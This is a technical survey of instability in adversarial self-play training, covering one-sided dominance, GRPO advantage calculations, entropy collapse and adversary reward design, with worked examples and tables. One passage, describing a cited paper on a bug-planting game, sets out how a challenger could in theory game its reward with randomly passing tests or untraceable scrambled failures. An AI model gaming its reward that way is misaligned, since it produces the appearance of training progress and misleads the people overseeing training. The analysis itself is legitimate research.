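# Instability in adversarial self-play: how one side comes to dominate, and how rewards can prevent it

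## How an adversary and a defender are trained against each other

Adversarial self-play trains machine-learning systems by having two players compete. The adversary earns reward when the defender fails, and the defender earns reward for succeeding despite the adversary. In most recent work both players are language models, and often a single model plays both parts under different instructions. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the word self-play for any training in which a model generates its own tasks or opponents. An adversary can keep producing new problems as the defender improves, which is useful because a model learns little from problems it can already solve and people write new ones slowly. But the contest often breaks down. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls training against a separate adversary model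 "notoriously unstable", and most of the research below tries to explain and fix this instability.

Training two models against each other is an older idea than language models. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network imitates real data, such as images, and a second sorts the imitations from the originals. Two papers from March 2017 applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from rewards. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues trained an adversary to knock simulated robots off balance. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues had one version of an agent, named Alice, set tasks for another, named Bob. By 2024 the idea had been applied to language models. Kuba and colleagues cite work from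 that year by Cheng and colleagues, in which self-play at a word game called Adversarial Taboo improved the models' reasoning. The literature is still very young. Most of the language-model systems discussed below date from 2025 and 2026, and 74% of the 1,250 papers on self-improving AI that Chen and colleagues collected date from 2026, though their search favoured recent work.

### One round of training

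Most systems follow the same steps. The adversary acts, and the defender makes several attempts at the resulting task. A checker marks each attempt; in mathematics, this is usually a program that compares the final answer with a known one. A training algorithm then adjusts both players to make the behavior that earned reward more likely.

The defender needs several attempts because a language model draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so it may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. The share of attempts that succeed is called the solve rate, written s, and is a rough measure of how hard the task currently is for the model.

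In *Seirênes*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) train a model on mathematics problems from existing collections. The model first answers a problem eight times without hints. Under a different instruction, the same model writes two misleading hints, typically half-true steps that lead away from the solution. It then attempts the problem eight more times with each hint, for a total of 24 attempts. The hints don't change the problem, so the checker can mark all 24 attempts against the same answer. Three separate updates follow, one each for the attempts without hints, the hints themselves and the attempts with a hint. A hint earns more reward the further it lowers the solve rate.

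Kuba and colleagues describe a training round that starts without any supplied problems. Their model writes a batch of N instructions and answers each one G times, and a separate scoring model rates the answers. Each answer's reward is its score. The reward for writing an instruction is minus the average score of its answers, so instructions that lead to poor answers earn a higher reward.

### Given questions and written questions

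The two rounds are different games, and many of the later arguments apply to only one. In *Seirênes* the adversary receives a question and disturbs it, while in Language Self-Play it writes the question itself. When the adversary writes the question, researchers usually call it the proposer (or challenger) and call the defender the solver.

When the adversary is given the question, the trainer can measure the defender with and without the adversary's hint. Suppose the defender answers correctly on six of eight attempts without the hint, a clean success rate of 0.75, and on two of eight with it. Apart from sampling noise, the drop of 0.5 is the effect of the hint. If the defender instead fails every attempt without the hint, no hint can lower its success rate, so the adversary has nothing to gain. How much the adversary can gain therefore depends partly on the question, which it does not choose.

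Pinto and colleagues built a physical version of this game to train control policies that would still work when moved from a simulator to a real robot. They treated every mismatch between the two, such as a different mass or more friction, as an extra force on the body. Their adversary applies such forces at chosen points, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper or the torso and both feet of a running "half-cheetah". The game is zero-sum, meaning that at each time step the adversary's reward is the defender's reward with the sign reversed. The defender learns for a number of iterations while the adversary stays fixed, and then the two switch. Across 50 runs per task with different random starts, defenders trained this way earned a higher average reward than conventionally trained ones on four of five tasks, even with no adversary present at the test. The fifth task, balancing a pendulum,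 was so easy that both did about equally well. Very large forces made learning unstable, and Pinto and colleagues point out that an unreasonably strong adversary can always stop the defender from achieving the task.

When the adversary writes the question, there is no undisturbed version to compare against. The proposer controls the difficulty completely, so its failures can't be blamed on an unlucky draw, but its question may have no answer or may not even make sense. Impossible questions and very hard ones produce the same solve rate of zero, and a proposer rewarded only for the solver's failures does best with questions that no one could answer. In the game designed by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, Alice had less room for this because she set each task by carrying it out. In one version, Bob had to repeat what she had done, so a solution always existed. A written question has no such guarantee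 and doesn't come with an answer key, which makes the checker much more delicate in this game than in the other.

### How a reward changes a model

Nearly all of these systems learn by policy gradient. A policy is the model seen as a rule for choosing outputs: given a prompt x, it produces an output y with probability π(y | x), which depends on the model's adjustable parameters θ. After the model has produced y and received reward R, the algorithm changes the parameters by

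change in θ ∝ R · ∇ log π(y | x)

The second factor is the direction to move the parameters to make this output more likely. The reward sets how far to move them. A high reward makes the output much more likely, a reward of zero causes no change, and a negative reward makes the output less likely.

The rule is noisy in this raw form. If every reward lies between 9 and 10, the algorithm strengthens every output it samples, and the small differences that matter show up only after very many samples. REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992, accounts for this by subtracting a baseline b, a reference value for the expected reward. The difference, R − b, is called the advantage. An output becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

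The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a baseline leaves the average update unchanged if it does not depend on the particular output. The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one, so an equal push on every output cancels out on average. The baseline removes noise, but it can also determine the sign of the update for a single sampled output. A reward of 0.3 strengthens an output when the baseline is 0.1 and weakens it when the baseline is 0.5. An adversary can therefore receive a positive reward for an attack and still become less likely to repeat it.

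Where should the baseline come from? A common earlier method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network to predict it, and for language models this network is typically about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model produces a group of G outputs for the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

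advantage of output i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Each output is therefore compared only with other outputs for the same prompt. DeepSeekMath sampled 64 outputs per question, but groups of eight are now common.

The right comparison group is less obvious for the adversary. Kuba and colleagues compare each question with the others in the same batch, so a question becomes more likely if the solver did worse on it than on the batch as a whole. They subtract the batch average but don't divide by the standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues use GRPO for the defender but a REINFORCE-style update for the adversary's hints, mainly to save computation, since a useful ranking would require many more hints per question. With only two hints, GRPO would give the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, regardless of how much they differed.

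Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words, so a model with low entropy nearly always produces the same thing. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes a frequent failure called entropy collapse, in which entropy falls quickly and the model stops finding new solutions. A KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a frozen reference copy, usually itself before training. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many developers of reasoning models now turn this penalty off. Kuba and colleagues kept it because, in self-play, it also discourages the proposer from producing meaningless strings that happen to defeat the solver.

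### A question attempted eight times

If the solver attempts a question eight times, earning 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and gets two right, its solve rate is 0.25. This is also the group's average reward, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.43, about −0.58. The total upward push on the two right attempts equals the total downward push on the six wrong ones.

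The same calculation for other results gives the following values.

| Right attempts out of 8 | Solve rate | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt | Strength of the whole update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none occurred | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
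| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | none occurred | 0 |

The last column comes from a result that Bay and Yearick (2026) proved for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If we ignore the KL penalty and consider only the first step on fresh samples, the update from one question points from the average wrong attempt towards the average right one. Its strength is √(k(G − k)) / G, where k is the number of right attempts. This is again the standard deviation.

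The strength is zero at 0/8 and 8/8 because the group has no contrast between success and failure to learn from. All the rewards are equal, so every attempt matches the group's average and the formula gives zero divided by zero; *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard practice of setting the advantage to 0. Omitting the division, as Kuba and colleagues do, changes the strengths in between to k(G − k) / G² but leaves both ends at zero. If a KL penalty is active, only that penalty contributes to the update. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a test on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. The advantages vanished and the penalty dominated the updates.

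Unanimous groups are common. If the solver's true chance of success on a question is p, all eight attempts agree with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is below 1% for a question the solver gets right half the time, and 66% for one it gets right one time in twenty. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives the extreme case of a small model with a success rate of 0.08% on school mathematics, for which 99.4% of groups would be entirely wrong. A different prompt, with three worked examples, raised the success rate to 18.3%, at which 80% of groups carry a signal. Using Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would give no signal. With groups of 64, the figure is still 17%. The model had solved about 11% of the problems always or never, and for those their formula gives no signal at any group size.

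### Why difficulty should follow from the reward

The solver therefore stops learning if the adversary makes every question impossible or every question easy. It learns from questions between these extremes, and which questions those are changes as it improves. If it now answers a question correctly in four of eight attempts, it may get all eight right after more training. Bay and Yearick simulated this drift with 6,000 prompts, each with its own one-parameter policy in place of a language model. As the policies improved on a fixed set of prompts, the share of groups that provided no learning signal rose towards 100%.

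Designers can respond with a hand-tuned curriculum, a schedule that moves from easy questions to hard ones at times fixed in advance. To set it well, they have to predict how fast the model will learn, and a schedule that suits one model may be wrong for a larger one or for another subject. The force limit in Pinto and colleagues' experiments is a similar setting. If the reward depends on the defender's current results, designers don't need this prediction, at least in principle, because the level of difficulty that earns the most reward rises as the defender improves. Sukhbaatar and colleagues made this argument in 2017, noting that curricula usually require "at least some manual specification" while Alice and Bob produced theirs automatically.

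Zhang and colleagues similarly claim that the reward design in *Seirênes* prevents common failures without hand-tuned curricula or extra stabilising tricks. This is true of the hints, because the reward adjusts how misleading they are, but it is less true of the questions. The supply of questions at a suitable level still depends on selection rules that the designers wrote. They chose a training set balanced by difficulty for each model beforehand, and during training they sample less often the problems that the model has mastered.

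## One-sided dominance: when one player wins so often that neither learns

A reward can adjust difficulty by itself only while results vary, both between attempts at the same question and between questions. In one-sided dominance, one player wins nearly every time, so this variation disappears and neither player can learn from the outcomes how to improve.

When one player always wins, both stop learning. Suppose a proposer's reward for each question is 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate on that question. If the solver gets everything right, the proposer's reward is 0 for every question, and if the solver always fails, it is 1 for every question. In both cases, each player's rewards are all equal, so both players' advantages are zero.

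*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) treats unanimous failure, rather than unanimous success, as the central case, because the solver has then produced no success for training to reinforce. A solver that always succeeds already has the skill. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) tracked the share of problems with no correct attempt across checkpoints of two GRPO variants and found that it correlated strongly and negatively with performance (r = −0.86). Part of this correlation is expected, because a weaker model fails more problems outright whether or not the missing training signal held it back.

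The adversary also wins more easily when it can write unanswerable questions. An adversary that can only disturb a given question does less damage. In Zhang and colleagues' game, for example, the model can keep learning from its attempts without hints even if every attempt with a hint fails.

### Disengagement in evolving populations

Researchers met the same failure earlier in evolutionary computation, where a program breeds two populations of candidate solutions and selects those that win contests against the other population. In *Caring versus Sharing*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2003) call it disengagement and demonstrate it in a simple game between 25 "hosts" and 25 "parasites". Each individual was a string of 100 bits, all zeros at the start, and the aim was to evolve as many ones as possible. In a contest, the string with more ones won. Selection used only the contest results, but Cartlidge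 and Bullock could measure actual progress by counting the ones.

Mutation was set to favor the parasites, producing ones three-quarters of the time in parasites and half the time in hosts. At some point every parasite beat every host it met. All parasites then had the same maximum score and all hosts the same minimum, so selection had no effect within either population. Mutation continued, and both populations lost much of what they had gained as parasites drifted back towards 75 ones and hosts towards 50, the numbers that mutation alone would produce. In a typical run this happened between generations 150 and 175 and again between 250 and 500.

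*Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) shows that disengagement can do lasting damage. In a run that stayed engaged, both populations reached the maximum of 100 ones. In a run with a stronger bias, both had about 50 ones by generation 150, then disengaged, and the gap between them became too wide to close by chance.

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy was to change the parasites' reward. If x is a parasite's score divided by that of the best current parasite, its fitness becomes

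f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

Fitness is highest at x = λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three-quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, while the best one has only 0.89. Parasites that sometimes lose therefore leave more offspring, and their losses show which hosts are better than others. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run from the same random seed and switched to this reward at generation 250, the second disengagement did not occur. They had to set λ with some care, because parasites that were too mild left both populations stuck at a mediocre level.

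The comparison with language models is imperfect because evolving populations keep mutating when selection stops, while a policy-gradient update with zero advantage doesn't change the model. Under dominance, a language model should therefore mostly stop improving rather than get worse, unless a KL penalty pulls it back towards its reference copy or a few accidental mixed groups push it in random directions.

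### Leads, cycles and mastery

A player can win most of the time without dominating in this sense. If the solver fails on average seven out of eight attempts against the adversary, 66% of groups of eight attempts still contain at least one success to learn from. Both players can keep learning as long as the rewards still reflect the loser's rare successes and the differences between the winner's moves.

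Cycling is a different failure, in which the players get plenty of information from the outcomes, but their gains don't accumulate. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), Goodfellow describes generative adversarial networks whose two players repeatedly undo each other's progress. The generator moves from one kind of image to another as the discriminator learns to reject each in turn. Each player improves against its current opponent but starts losing again to some earlier ones it used to beat, so testing it against saved copies of those opponents would reveal the cycling. The two failures can also occur together. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025), which calls dominance "detachment", notes that partly detached populations can still oscillate.

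A solve rate of 1 can mean that the solver has learned the whole subject or that the proposer is weak. Training stops in both cases, and the trainer can tell them apart only by testing the solver on questions that the proposer did not write.

A middling solve rate doesn't prove that the players are learning, either. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) analyzes a game in which a challenger plants bugs in software and a solver repairs them. With eight attempts per bug, the challenger's expected reward is highest at a solve rate of around 0.2. A challenger that controls the tests could write one that passes at random with that probability. It would then earn its highest expected reward whatever the solver did, and the solver would get groups with both successes and failures, and nonzero advantages, that reflect only chance. If the tests are fixed,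 the challenger could plant random failures in the code itself and scramble the code until no one can find them. This argument is theoretical, and the paper notes that a challenger unaware of its own situation may never find such a strategy. But it explains why dominance has to be defined by what the players can learn from the outcomes, rather than by the share of wins, which is only a symptom.

### A generator that can't fool the discriminator

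Generative adversarial networks are the oldest worked example in neural networks. For each image, the discriminator outputs D, its estimate of the probability that the image is real. In the original game, from *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014), the generator minimizes log(1 − D) by raising D. Early in training, the generator's images are poor, so the discriminator confidently rejects them and the generator learns very little from this.

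The reason is in the derivative. The discriminator first computes a score a, called the logit, which can be any number, and then turns it into a probability with D = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). The slope of D with respect to a is D(1 − D). By the chain rule,

d/da log(1 − D) = −D

d/da (−log D) = −(1 − D)

The second line is for an alternative loss, −log D, that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed for this problem. Both losses reward the generator for raising D, and both have the same resting point. But if the discriminator gives a fake image a 1% chance of being real, the gradient sent back towards the generator starts at size 0.01 with the original loss and 0.99 with the alternative. The two gradients are equal at D = 0.5. The image and the discriminator are the same in both calculations, so whether the loser learns depends on the reward as well as the opponent's strength.

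Goodfellow argues in the tutorial that it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, because the generator needs an accurate estimate of how its images differ from real ones, and only a very good discriminator can supply it. If the gradient vanishes, he recommends changing the game so that the gradient survives, rather than weakening the discriminator. The alternative loss makes the game no longer zero-sum, and its only purpose is to give each player a strong gradient when that player is losing.

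Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, explain why the discriminator gets so far ahead. The generator's images fill only a thin slice of the space of all possible images, and real images probably do as well. Two thin slices hardly ever overlap on more than a negligible part, so a perfect discriminator exists. It is also flat around nearly every image, which means that small changes to the pixels don't alter its verdict and the generator can't find out which changes would help. If the actual discriminator is within a distance ε of this perfect one, the generator's gradient under the original loss is smaller than

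M · ε / (1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the generated images respond to the generator's parameters. The bound shrinks to zero as the discriminator improves.

They checked this by training an image generator for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, freezing it, and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100%, sometimes in fewer than 50 steps. This happened even after 25 passes, when the generator's images looked remarkably good. After 4,000 steps, the generator's gradient had fallen by as much as five orders of magnitude.

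In the same experiment, the alternative loss produced gradients that grew as the discriminator improved, but they also became noisier, and following them made the images worse. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if the discriminator's errors were pure noise, independent from point to point, the updates would have infinite variance and no preferred direction. They concede that this assumption is too strong, which is why they also measured the effect. The 0.99 in the calculation above is therefore only the strength of the gradient at the discriminator's score. The resulting update to the generator's parameters may still point the wrong way.

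Only part of this remedy carries over to language models. As Goodfellow points out, the generator receives the gradient of its reward as well as the reward, so it can learn something from a single rejected image. A language-model solver receives only a mark for each attempt. If all eight attempts are wrong, their marks are equal, so any formula applied to the marks gives equal numbers and the advantages stay at zero. Designers have to either grade the attempts more finely, for example with partial credit, or change which questions the solver sees or how much its attempts vary.

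### A solver that stops varying its answers

The second of these options mattered a great deal in an experiment in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). The solver wrote mathematical proofs in Lean 4, a language whose compiler checks each proof automatically. The solver and proposer started as copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model and then trained separately. In each round, the proposer wrote one simpler, related question for every problem still unsolved in a fixed set of 3,323, and the solver made eight attempts at each original problem and each new question. The proposer received no reward for a question if every attempt failed or if the question's solve rate was among the highest 30% in the batch. Otherwise, the reward was 1 − s, where s is the solve rate, multiplied by a quality score from a third model, the guide.

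Bailey and colleagues ran this system with two different training objectives for the solver. CISPO compares each attempt with the average of its group, as GRPO does, and limits how much weight any single token can have in the update. REINFORCE^(1/2) trains only on correct proofs, without penalizing wrong ones, and only on questions the solver gets right in at most half of its attempts. For both objectives, Bailey and colleagues used the learning rate that had worked best without a proposer.

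With CISPO, the solver's entropy collapsed rapidly. The solver almost always gave the same answer to a given question, so solve rates clustered at 0 and 1. Such questions give the proposer no reward, and it did not learn. The projected final share of solved problems was about the same as for CISPO without a proposer. With REINFORCE^(1/2), the entropy held steady, the proposer learned to write questions with a spread of solve rates, and the projected share was 7% higher than for the same objective without a proposer.

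A calculation shows how low entropy produces this pattern. Suppose the solver has one right and one wrong approach to a question and picks the right one 30% of the time. A group of eight attempts then has a 94% chance of containing both successes and failures. Now suppose training raises each approach's probability to the fourth power and rescales them to sum to 1. The solver then picks the right approach only about 3% of the time, and only 23% of groups are mixed. On a second question, where the solver started at 70%, its success rate rises to about 97%, and the share of mixed groups also falls from 94% to 23%. The average success rate over the two questions is 50% both before and after, so neither player appears to be winning overall, even though the solver now fails nearly every attempt at the first question and succeeds on nearly every attempt at the second.

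The experiment is good evidence that the solver's training method can leave the proposer with little to learn from. It is weaker evidence that entropy is the cause, because the two objectives also differ in which questions they use and how they treat wrong proofs, and the runs had different learning rates. Bailey and colleagues present the link between the solver's entropy and the proposer's learning as a hypothesis. They think CISPO could still work with an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, and trying this would test the hypothesis more directly.

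It is also unclear whether self-play itself raises or lowers entropy. REINFORCE^(1/2) lost entropy slowly without a proposer, so Bailey and colleagues suspect that the proposer's new questions stabilized it. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found the opposite tendency in Absolute Zero, a system in which a model writes and solves its own coding tasks. Entropy fell during self-play, and it fell less when the proposer role was not updated. The paper attributes this to training both roles, which it says doubles the pressure on the model. That explanation would make sense when both roles share parameters, but the solver and proposer in Bailey and colleagues' work had separate parameters.

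### Two opposite collapses in a student project

*When Can a Model Write Its Own Curriculum?* (Allen and Stäblein, 2026), a Stanford course report, describes dominance in both directions within one small project. The task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 44 from 26, 4 and 2. The proposer and solver were copies of a model with only half a billion parameters, and a brute-force program removed unsolvable questions.

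In one run, the proposer had a high learning rate and a weak KL penalty. Its questions became easier until the solver got nearly all of them right and the proposer's reward fell to zero. Results on 50 held-out problems then split towards the extremes. The solver failed all 16 attempts on 19 problems and succeeded at least 12 times on another 19. Some of those failures may have been due to a length limit, which nearly all of the failed attempts hit before reaching an answer.

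In the other run, the learning rate was ten times lower and the KL penalty 20 times stronger. This time the questions were too hard. Even on the steps that produced solvable questions, the average solve rate was 0.17, well below the reward's target of 0.4. A programming error also discarded some solvable questions. The software needed batch sizes in multiples of eight and rounded down, so whenever the proposer wrote fewer than eight solvable questions, it discarded them all. The proposer received a reward on only 29% of steps.

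Allen and Stäblein attribute the opposite outcomes to the update settings, but the runs also differed in the proposer's reward formula and in whether the solver also practiced on ordinary problems. The hard questions may not have been a collapse, because the proposer hardly learned in that run, and a small model that has learned only the format writes mostly unsolvable questions anyway. This fits the argument in *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) that the stability of self-play depends on which questions enter training as well as on the reward.

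### How to recognize dominance

The average solve rate can hide dominance, so a trainer needs to see the distribution of solve rates across individual questions. The table lists the expected readings for each state.

| State | Solve rates on the adversary's questions | Groups with zero advantage | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy lead for either player | Spread out, mostly above or below 0.5 | A minority | Rising |
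| Defender dominates a weak adversary | Piled up at 1 | Nearly all | Flat, with room to improve |
| Defender has mastered the task | Piled up at 1 | Nearly all | Close to its ceiling |
| Adversary dominates | Piled up at 0 | Nearly all | Flat or falling |
| Defender has become near-deterministic | Piled up at both 0 and 1 | Nearly all | Flat |
| Players are cycling | Spread out, shifting over time | A minority | Up and down, with no lasting gain |
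| Questions depend on chance | In the middle | A minority | Flat |

A steep fall in entropy gives an earlier warning of the near-deterministic case. A low level means little by itself. Lean proofs have low entropy from the start because so much of their wording is fixed.

The share of groups with zero advantage is the most direct measure of one-sided dominance, but some training software hides it. *DAPO* (2025) describes a system that keeps drawing questions until the batch is full, discarding any with a solve rate of 0 or 1. Every update then contains a signal, even if the system discards 95% of questions and has to try about 20 for each one it keeps. The trainer therefore has to count the zero-advantage groups before the system discards them. A rising count is normal on a fixed set of problems, and DAPO's own training showed one for problems that the model always solved. In self-play, a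 rising count means that the adversary is failing to keep up.

Held-out accuracy is the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on the proposer's questions. The solver's reward can rise just because the questions get easier. For example, if a solver gets 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones right, its average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.74 when the proposer moves from 50% easy questions to 90%, even though the solver has learned nothing. The reward can also stay flat while the solver improves, if the questions get harder at the same rate.

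After Allen and Stäblein corrected their programming error, the solver's reward became a misleading guide to its accuracy. The proposer now received a steady signal, the solve rate moved through the intended range, and the solver's average reward peaked at 0.65, the highest of any of their self-play runs. But the best saved model from that run solved only 45.5% of held-out problems on a single attempt, compared with 51.5% for the run with the error and 54.7% for ordinary training without a proposer. Later in the run, the reward crashed for about 25 steps and then returned to its earlier level, but held-out accuracy did not recover and was down to 36.2% near the end. With 50 test problems and one run per setting, the exact gaps are uncertain, but someone watching only the reward would have picked the wrong run and assumed the crash had done no harm.

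## Punishing the adversary when questions are too easy

The defender can also come to dominate because the adversary's reward disrupts the adversary's training. If the defender has already mastered a question, no attack on it will work. A reward that counts each failure as a loss then discourages whatever the adversary tried, even if the same attack would have worked on a harder question. This is over-penalisation, which means punishing the adversary for outcomes it could not have changed, or so often that it can no longer produce usable output. Zhang and colleagues call it a common instability of self-play, though they cite no case of it and report no experiment that isolates it.

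The claim has four steps:

1. On an easy question, every attack fails.
2. Common rewards score these failures as losses.
3. Repeated losses damage the adversary.
4. The defender then dominates.

The third step is the hardest to establish, because on average the losses cancel out.

### Questions on which no attack works

A question is easy in this sense if the defender gets it right whatever the adversary currently does. A high success rate without hints isn't enough. If the defender gets eight out of eight right without a hint and two out of eight with one, the question is ideal for the adversary. Easy questions can become common. By step 206 of one run, a 4-billion-parameter model trained by Zhang and colleagues had mastered 52% of its 6,853 problems, meaning that at some step it got every attempt at the problem right, with and without hints.

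But an attack can have an effect even when the defender answers correctly all eight times. If an attack lowers the defender's chance of success on each attempt from 100% to 95%, the defender still gets all eight right about two times in three. A penalty for losing 8/8 therefore also punishes weak attacks that the adversary could have improved.

### How rewards score a failed attack

Let s be the defender's success rate under an attack. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) gives the adversary a reward of 1 − s. Kuba and colleagues use the negative of the average score, which equals −s if right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0. If a game gives the adversary +1 for each attempt the defender fails and −1 for each one it succeeds at, the adversary's average reward is 1 − 2s.

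| Defender's right answers out of 8 | 1 − s | −s | 1 − 2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

All three formulas rank attacks in the same order, but they treat a failed attack differently if the algorithm uses the reward without a baseline. When the defender resists an attack in all 8 attempts, a reward of 1 − s gives 0, so the attack doesn't change the adversary. The other two formulas give −1, which makes the attack less likely. Under −s, even a perfect attack earns only 0, so the adversary never receives a positive reward.

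With a batch-wide baseline, even a reward of 1 − s can punish the adversary for an easy question. Suppose a batch contains two attacks, one on an easy question with a reward of 0 and one on a medium question with a reward of 0.75. The batch average is 0.375, so their advantages are −0.375 and +0.375. The algorithm discourages the attack on the easy question, although no other attack would have done better. The other two formulas don't help, since −s gives the same advantages and 1 − 2s doubles them.

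If the adversary writes several attacks for each question, the algorithm can compare each attack only with others on the same question. Suppose two attacks on the easy question both earn 0, and two on the medium question earn 0.75 and 0.25.

| Attack | Reward | Advantage, batch-wide baseline | Advantage, per-question baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, first attack | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Easy question, second attack | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
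| Medium question, stronger attack | 0.75 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Medium question, weaker attack | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |

The batch-wide baseline punishes both attacks that could not have succeeded, but not the weaker attack on the medium question, which had room to improve. The per-question baseline does the reverse. GRPO uses a per-question baseline, which requires many more attempts by the defender.

There are also baselines between these two. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026), in *One Offset, Two Directions*, study solvers whose attempts at one question follow different strategies, and use the baseline

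overall mean + λ · (subgroup mean − overall mean)

where a subgroup is the set of attempts that share a strategy. If the batch is the group and each question is a subgroup, λ = 0 gives the batch-wide baseline and λ = 1 the per-question one. An attack on the easy question in the table then has an advantage of −0.25 · (1 − λ). In their own experiments, values of 0.3 and −0.3 both produced slightly more problems with at least one right answer in 16 attempts than λ = 0 did, and −0.3 was usually the better of the two. So comparing like with like isn't always best for a solver, which can learn something from credit for a good strategy. An adversary that doesn't choose its question can learn nothing from credit for an easy draw.

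A batch average can even penalize attacks on questions of reasonable difficulty. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) points out that a few very high rewards can raise the average so much that competent outputs fall below it. If seven attacks earn 0.25 and one earns 1, the average is 0.34, and training makes the seven less likely. The paper proposes replacing the average with a quantile, such as the median. In this example the median is 0.25, so the seven would not be penalized.

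### Why the losses cancel on average

Let q be a question that the trainer supplies, a an attack and π(a | q) the probability that the adversary produces it. Now add to every reward an amount c(q) that depends on the question but not on the attack. The expected update for that question gains the term

Σₐ π(a | q) · c(q) · ∇ log π(a | q)

= c(q) · Σₐ ∇π(a | q)

= c(q) · ∇ Σₐ π(a | q)

= c(q) · ∇1 = 0

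The second line holds because π · ∇ log π = ∇π, and the last line holds because the probabilities of all attacks sum to 1 for any model parameters. The extra term is zero for every question, so it is also zero on average over questions, as long as the adversary has no influence on which questions it gets. Using the same parameters for all questions doesn't change this.

On a hopeless question, every attack earns the same reward, so the reward depends only on the question. The expected update is then zero, whether the reward is 0, −1 or −100. Adding a constant to the reward also leaves the expected update unchanged, so −s and 1 − s give the same expected update, and 1 − 2s gives twice that.

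The result also covers the batch-wide baseline, with a small correction. Subtracting the average reward of the other attacks in the batch doesn't change the expected update, because those rewards don't depend on the attack being scored. Including the attack's own reward in the average multiplies the expected update by (B − 1)/B for a batch of B attacks, but doesn't change its direction. The result is no longer exact if the algorithm also divides by the batch's standard deviation, which varies with the attacks sampled.

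When the adversary is given its question, the objective therefore does not push it towards bad attacks. Any damage must come from the difference between the expected update and the actual training updates, which depend on a limited number of samples and on the optimizer.

### What a single loss does

Suppose the adversary knows two attacks on a hopeless question and picks attack A with probability 0.9 and attack B with probability 0.1. Both earn −1. Leaving out the learning rate, the two possible updates to the attacks' logits (the scores behind their probabilities) are:

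| Sampled attack | How often | Change to A's logit | Change to B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 10% | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The average change is zero for both attacks. But nine updates out of ten follow a try of A and move probability from A to B, while one in ten moves it back. In a batch of eight samples, there is a 43% chance that B never comes up, in which case all eight updates push probability towards B.

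A language model has far more than two options at each word, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) derives how a negative update redistributes probability among them. If the sampled word has probability p, the update lowers its logit in proportion to p(1 − p) and raises every other word's logit in proportion to p times that word's own probability. The most likely of the other words therefore gain most. *e3* (2025) proves, in a simplified model, that a negative update raises entropy by roughly p² when the sampled action is wrong but very likely and every other action is unlikely.

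Higher entropy helps an adversary if it leads to new attacks. But there are far more ways to write a useless hint than a convincing one, so if losses keep flattening the distribution, more of the adversary's output is likely to be useless. This is the plausible core of the third step, and several features of real training make the problem worse.

The size of the penalty relative to the signal matters because a reward of −1 on a hopeless question adds noise to the gradient, while a reward of 0 adds none. Averaging over a batch of 256 independent attacks reduces the noise to one-sixteenth of that from a single attack. But Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, divides each step by the typical size of recent gradients. If most of the questions are hopeless, the gradient is mostly noise, and Adam can enlarge it to a full-sized step. Cutting the penalty from −1 to −0.1 may therefore help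 much less than it appears to.

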